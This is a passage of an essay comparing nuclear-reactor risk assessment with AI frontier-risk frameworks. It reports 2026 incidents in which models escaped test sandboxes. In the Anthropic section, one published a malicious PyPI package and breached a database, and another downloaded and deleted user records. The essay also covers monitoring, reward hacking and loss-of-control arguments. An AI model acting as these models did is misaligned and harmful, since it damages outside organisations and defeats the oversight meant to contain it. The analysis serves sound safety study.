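In none of these cases was the basic hazard beyond anyone's imagination. The larger problem was that people trusted a judgement of improbability that turned out to be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, they argue, the result holds only if the theory, the model and the arithmetic are all sound. The full probability has to include the chance that they are not:

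P(accident) = P(accident | sound) × P(sound) + P(accident | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts a risk at 1 in 10 million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and if it is, the real risk is 1 in 1,000. Then:

(0.0000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000011

The total risk is about 1.1 in a million, eleven times the stated figure, and over 90 percent of it comes from the possibility of error in the analysis. If engineers improve the plant until the calculated risk is ten times lower, the total falls only to about 1.01 in a million. If reviewers halve the chance of a serious flaw in the analysis, the total falls to about 0.6 in a million. Beyond a certain point, checking the analysis reduces the risk more than improving the design does.

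General Electric's estimate for a failed shutdown, less than one in 400 trillion, is an extreme case. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the company had overlooked a shared cause of failure, and shutdowns would then fail at Epler's rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability of failure would be about one in a million per attempted shutdown, or 400 million times the company's figure.

The main weakness of the method is that both of the added numbers are guesses. An analysis can also overstate the risk, as the AEC's deliberately pessimistic dose calculations probably did. But when an analysis puts the risk at 1 in 10 million, the true risk can be lower by at most that amount, while it could be thousands of times higher. The formula does not give the true probability, but it gives a reason to distrust any figure far smaller than the chance of a mistake.

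One common flaw is that the list of accidents is incomplete, as Hanauer had worried. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, recalls that Kaplan and Garrick suggested in 1981 adding one category for all the scenarios left off the list, but nobody knows what probability to give it.

Derbyshire's remedy comes from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who asked how surprised people would be by an outcome instead of how probable it was. Suppose analysts give three scenarios probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and then think of a fourth. Because the total must stay at 100, they have to reduce at least one of the earlier figures, even if they have learned nothing new about those scenarios. Ratings of surprise do not have to add up to a fixed total, so the analysts can leave the old ones alone. But a regulator cannot multiply a degree of surprise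 by a number of deaths, and so gets little help in deciding how much to spend.

### Can an accident prove the assessment wrong?

Downer argues that accidents rarely damage the reputation of the assessments that had ruled them out. After Fukushima he found four kinds of defence:

- The assessment did not fail, because the event was beyond the design basis. The American Nuclear Society said the plant "could actually be considered a 'success'" given the scale of the disaster.
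- The failure has no bearing on other plants, because this was an old reactor under a weak Japanese regulator.
- The calculations were sound, but people broke the rules. Press reports said that TEPCO had concealed safety breaches for years.
- Experts have found the mistake and corrected it. The NRC, for example, decided that its assessments had given too little weight to threats to emergency generators.

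Downer accepts that each defence contains some truth, but together they could excuse almost any failure. The design-basis defence comes from the convention itself, under which a designer who never claimed that the plant could survive a 15-metre wave has made no error when such a wave destroys it. Downer also argues that people who call reactors safe because that tsunami will not recur are assuming that the industry has foreseen every other hazard.

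Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, explain why this matters more for reactors than for most machines. People trust engineers' claims about bridges and phones because they can see bridges stand and phones connect. Testing reactors' claimed failure rates in the same way would take thousands of years. Downer and Ramana also say that catastrophic accidents have occurred far more often than official assessments promised.

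Whether that is true depends on the assessment. Before 2011, an often-quoted figure was one severe accident per 100,000 reactor-years, which implies an expected 0.2 accidents over the roughly 20,000 reactor-years in the Idaho paper. There have been three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima, counting its three meltdowns as one because they shared a cause. If the figure were right, the chance of at least three accidents would be about 1 in 900. Defenders can reasonably exclude Chernobyl, a Soviet design without a Western-style containment, but the chance of at least two would still be only about 1 in 57.

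The 1974 draft of WASH-1400, however, estimated one accident in about 17,000 reactor-years, which implies 1.2 accidents over the same period. Three accidents are well within the range of chance at that rate. The record is strong evidence against the most optimistic figures, but it does not show that analysts cannot produce a reasonable estimate.

### Where should the analysis stop?

Defenders of the convention reply that an analyst who refuses to exclude anything can never finish. Clarke says that "worst cases can always be worse", and had expected Katrina to make the Mississippi flood New Orleans as well. His examples range from the *Hindenburg* airship fire to human extinction, and Christianity Today's *What, Me Worry?*, a review of his book, complains that the idea is too elastic to be of much use. An engineer has to build a wall to a particular height, which the instruction to "consider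 the worst" does not specify.

Imagining the worst may not favour the safer option. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) notes that a new nuclear plant could melt down, but without it a country could run short of power and collapse into anarchy. Someone who considers only worst cases can therefore argue for either choice. Schneier also objects that such thinking covers only half of a cost-benefit comparison and wrongly requires the person proposing a plan to prove that disaster is impossible. These are good objections to replacing probability with imagination, but they are weaker against Clarke, who asks for both.

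The defence based on cost is harder to answer. According to Goumri (2022), both supporters and opponents of nuclear expansion kept asking "how safe is safe enough?" in the 1960s and 1970s. The question matters because money spent on one hazard is not available for another. Suppose a company can afford to remove only one of two hazards. The first has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of killing 10,000 people, or an average of 0.001 deaths a year. The second has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing ten, or an average of 0.01. Removing the second hazard would save ten times as many lives on average, but a company that always protected against the worst case would remove the first.

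That conclusion depends on the 1 in 10 million figure. If the possibility of a flawed analysis raises it to 1.1 in a million, as in the earlier example, the larger accident causes an average of 0.011 deaths a year, and removing it becomes the slightly better choice. The same doubt hardly changes the estimate for the smaller accident, because 1 in 1,000 is already large compared with the likely effect of an error. Cost is a sound reason to leave some accidents out, but the comparison is least reliable for the rare, very harmful accidents that the convention usually excludes.

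### Margins, and the rules after Fukushima

The convention's defenders also argue that protection against a credible accident helps in worse ones. According to *Your Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on Wellock's history, the early designers reasoned that a plant that could contain the worst event they could reasonably imagine should cope with almost anything else.

The defenders' best example is Three Mile Island, where hydrogen from the damaged core burned inside the containment and raised the pressure to 28 pounds per square inch. The designers had built the containment for about 60, mainly because it had to hold the steam from a large pipe break. It held, and very little radiation reached the public. Downer's own evidence includes another example, the North Anna plant, whose reactors shut down safely after an earthquake in Virginia exceeded the plant's design basis in August 2011.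 They later returned to service.

Margins help when the unexpected accident strains something that the designers made stronger than necessary. At Three Mile Island, the operators restored cooling before the molten fuel could escape the steel vessel, so the containment never had to withstand the full "China syndrome" that had worried the AEC's advisers. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 emergency generators. Extra generators of the same kind in the same basements would have flooded too, but the one that kept working was air-cooled and stood on higher ground, and it helped operators save reactors 5 and 6.

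The rules that followed rely less on predicting an accident's cause. Downer notes that before the accident, the NRC had guidelines for severe accidents but made training in them voluntary. In March 2012 it ordered every American plant to prepare for an external event beyond its design basis. Owners must assume that all the reactors on a site lose their normal and backup alternating-current power and their usual source of cooling water. They must then keep the fuel cool, first with installed equipment, then with portable pumps and generators, and finally with supplies from elsewhere, for which the industry set up two shared depots in Tennessee and Arizona. France also required a "hardened core" of essential equipment that could survive more extreme earthquakes and floods than the plant was originally designed for.

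This is close to what Clarke recommended, because the planning starts from a badly damaged plant and needs no probability for the event that damaged it. It also gives the analysis a stopping point, since owners prepare for a defined loss of equipment instead of an endless series of larger waves, and it is much cheaper than rebuilding every plant to withstand such waves. Critics see a different motive. *"Worst Cases" Reimagined in a Post-COVID Context* (2025) argues that the American industry effectively took control of the debate by offering technical measures as the solution.

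The portable equipment still has to survive the disaster, so the NRC again had to decide which disasters to count. After Fukushima it had made owners recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards with modern methods, and some of the results exceeded the original design basis. Its staff proposed requiring owners to protect the equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners made the 2012 requirements permanent, but voted three to two to remove that provision and handle the higher hazards plant by plant.

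## Which AI failures are treated as credible, and on what grounds?

The owner of a reactor has to convince a regulator that the plant can survive a set of accidents called its design basis. AI companies have largely decided for themselves which failures to prepare for. OpenAI sets out its choices in its Preparedness Framework, which serves a similar purpose to a design basis, though OpenAI does not call it one. The framework lists the dangers that OpenAI must test for and guard against before it releases a model, and gives other dangers less attention or none.

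### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a *Tracked Category*, with the closest testing and the strictest safeguards, only if the risk it creates passes five tests:

- **Plausible:** "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm".
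- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the threshold above.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it from following.

Three capabilities pass: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself, which OpenAI calls self-improvement.

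The plausibility test is easy to meet, because an analyst has to describe how the harm could come about but does not have to show that its frequency exceeds a cut-off. The measurability test is more restrictive. OpenAI lists five other capabilities as *Research Categories*, which it studies but does not track in the same way. One is helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons. The other four are the main ingredients of a loss of control: acting for long periods without human direction, copying itself and resisting shutdown, deliberately underperforming on safety tests, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI does not track the first two of these four in the same way because it considers its accounts of how they would cause harm not yet mature enough.

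A danger can therefore rank lower because nobody knows how to test for it, although that does not make it less likely. The AEC, by contrast, could not calculate the probability of a meltdown, so for its siting rule it assumed that a meltdown would happen and worked out the radiation doses. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

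The objection is fair, but a Research Category still has consequences. Once a model reaches the "High" threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on the safeguards that would stop the model from causing severe harm on its own. American regulators similarly required protection against failed reactor shutdowns without ever making them ordinary design-basis accidents. OpenAI dropped political persuasion altogether, though an earlier version of its framework had tracked it, because the company judged that it did not fit the criteria. OpenAI now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

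OpenAI approves its own models for release, whereas a nuclear operator needs a licence from a separate regulator. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. Employees can report suspected violations, and the group can ask outside experts for an opinion, but OpenAI's framework gives outsiders no way to appeal.

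### A second list, written for the law

In May 2026 the company published a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers "foreseeable and material risks" of severe harm, and its list is longer:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
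|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident |
| Biological, chemical and cyber | Tracked | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research only | Covered, though most safeguards target biological and chemical threats |
| Manipulation | Excluded | Covered, with an "exploratory" approach |
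| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked, the rest research only | Covered, with mostly "exploratory" risk tiers |

An AI failure that killed 500 people would be ten times the newer document's figure of 50 but still fall short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it reflects the company's own practices. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document, it said the framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

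"Foreseeable and material" leaves as much room for judgement as "credible" does. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for most of these risks, but the tiers describe what a model can do and set no limit on how often an accident may happen. The company has leaned towards caution in one respect, treating some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

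### The accident came during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. One unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

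OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of its frontier models and on its frontier training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. It had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools. WASH-1400 had exposed a similar mistake in reactor design, where engineers had planned for the largest pipe break but most of the risk came from smaller failures.

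Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at the High threshold needed strong security during development, but the full set of safeguards had to be ready only before deployment. Only the higher "Critical" threshold required them throughout development. In April 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. By 18 August 2026 it had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached it, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) it was still rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

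OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Its new monitors check a model's internal activity at every step and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use.

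The company also redesigned its networks so that one compromised program or service alone could not give a model unauthorised access to the internet. Reactor designers follow a similar rule when they assume that one vital component will fail. These measures, like the portable pumps that American plants bought after Fukushima, do not depend on predicting exactly how an accident will begin. Constantin quotes Pachocki's explanation: "For AI, you should expect the unexpected".

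### The dispute over loss of control

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against building policy around loss of control. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, speculative because nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero. There is no record of AI takeovers comparable to the failure records engineers use to count how often valves stick.

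Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to try out a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and a system that carried out instructions recklessly should fail at that stage. They prefer measures that help against many kinds of failure, such as monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes. They warn that drastic restrictions on who may build AI could concentrate power and create new dangers.

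Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, has long put a substantial probability on an AI takeover. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people. OpenAI describes the same problem, known as *reward hacking*, and expects it to become more dangerous as models learn skills such as cyberattack. A more capable model can find more ways to earn a high score without doing the job, including deceiving or disabling whatever checks its work. If the model succeeds in this, its operators can no longer notice and correct the problem.

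The argument that borrows most directly from engineering is in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. At a refinery, an exploding reactor vessel counts as credible and a meteor strike does not. For advanced AI, the author treats human extinction as the worst credible scenario, on the ground that people widely acknowledge it could happen.

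The author then compares a probability of 5 to 10 percent, from a 2023 survey of AI experts, with the risk accepted at a well-run refinery, very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of one death. The survey figure is a total for the whole field, so the two are not directly comparable. But even 5 percent spread evenly over a century would come to about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the refinery's figure and for a far worse outcome.

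The survey is weak evidence for the probability itself. Some of the reactor experts Brookhaven polled in the 1950s refused to give a number, and AI experts have even less experience to draw on. The MIRI author concedes that the field has no historical data but argues that the conclusion would hold even if the true probability were several orders of magnitude lower. The argument therefore depends mainly on the size of the harm, much as Clarke's possibilistic thinking does.

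Much of the disagreement is about who has to supply the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want better evidence before governments adopt drastic policies. The MIRI author replies that mature industries do not start an operation until they can show that it is safe enough. Reactors are normally held to this second rule, but the AEC could apply it only because it had a specific accident to analyse. Christiano's argument at least describes a mechanism whose early stages researchers can look for in present-day models.

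### Four break-ins

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the cybersecurity safeguards it includes in released models, which is standard for these tests.

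In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number to register one. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service and opened a PyPI account. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

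Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

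Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. It then realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

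These incidents partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. An ordinary configuration error made the incidents possible, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four. It found no sign that the models coordinated with each other, pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight. No evidence suggests that staff would have been unable to switch the models off, so the incidents fell well short of a takeover.

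But the incidents weaken the expectation that early trials will safely expose a reckless system. The accidents happened during the trials themselves, in runs that each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic's other pre-release checks had shown no sign of misalignment this severe, and the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. Its list of tests was incomplete, as Hanauer had feared lists of reactor accidents would be.

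Whether the incidents count as loss of control depends on the definition. They do not count if the term requires that operators be unable to stop the system. OpenAI's broader definition includes evading a developer's controls and autonomous conduct that would be theft if a person did it. Taking a company's user data comes close to such conduct.

Anthropic's figures also show how much depended on the barrier. Its first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one run in 23,500. When researchers later recreated the conditions in a simulation, however, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way in roughly 30 percent of trials. Suppose that isolation fails, with no legitimate solution available, in one run out of 10,000:

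Mythos 5: 1/10,000 × 0.8 = 80 harmful runs per million

Newer models: 1/10,000 × 0.3 = 30 harmful runs per million

The better-behaved models reduce the risk by more than half, but even for them, isolation does most of the work.

Adding a monitor helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the model. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's false claim that the environment was simulated. That claim would have made both the model's restraint and the check on it fail. Epler warned about this kind of shared cause in reactor shutdowns.

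Anthropic also changed its judgement of the incidents. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of them, which the company then regarded as closer to operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their beliefs. The missed fourth incident and the revised explanation are both examples of the flawed analysis that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg wanted assessors to allow for.

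### How far does the engineering analogy go?

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five sectors combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks, and they recommend the same combination for AI. Under their proposal, developers would model how hazards lead to harm, independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

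Some critics fault AI companies for measuring mainly what a model can do. A capability score is one input to a risk estimate, just as the amount of radioactive material in the core is for a nuclear reactor. The score does not measure how likely it is that the model's safeguards will fail or that someone will try to misuse the model.

The estimates are harder to make for AI models than for reactors. Even commercial reactors have not run long enough to show that a large pipe break is as rare as their designers believe. AI models can build up experience much faster, but they also run far more often. Suppose a company runs a new model 300,000 times without a serious incident. By the same calculation as for the pipes, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000, which would mean ten incidents a day at a million runs a day. The next model may behave differently, so the old record is weak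 evidence about how it will behave.

Anthropic could replay its incidents and change one clue at a time. AI developers have this advantage over nuclear engineers, who cannot rerun Fukushima with a higher sea wall. But a replay is a simulation, and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in one, so Anthropic is cautious about how well the results predict behaviour in the real world.

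Guaranteeing safety is a bigger problem. Engineers understand steel well enough to argue that a ductile steel pipe will leak before it breaks. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers have no blueprint for a modern AI model, whose internal structure comes from fitting a vast number of values to data. They want research into systems that developers can prove are safe.

OpenAI hopes to adopt another engineering tool, the *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe this in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration because the new and complex behaviour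 that emerges at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Inspection can also change an AI system if developers train it in response to what they find. The MIRI author distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre. If developers find that a model deceives them in a test and then train it to pass that test, they may teach it to be honest or to hide the deception better. A clean result afterwards is consistent with both. Inspectors can miss a corroded pipe, as happened at Mihama, but inspecting a pipe does not make its corrosion harder to detect.

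Finally, an analyst can calculate an upper limit on the release from a reactor, even if every barrier fails, because the core holds a known amount of radioactive material. The harm an AI model can do, by contrast, depends on what it can reach, and that can grow during the accident. Mythos 5, for example, began its exercise without an email address or a PyPI account and ended it with access to a company's database.

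The NRC's proposal for very small reactors deals with this problem by capping their nuclear material. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggest a similar limit on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Such a cap would restrict the hazard itself instead of relying only on barriers around it. But AI capability is harder to measure than uranium, which inspectors can weigh. One of OpenAI's existing thresholds is a model as useful to each of its researchers as a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant".
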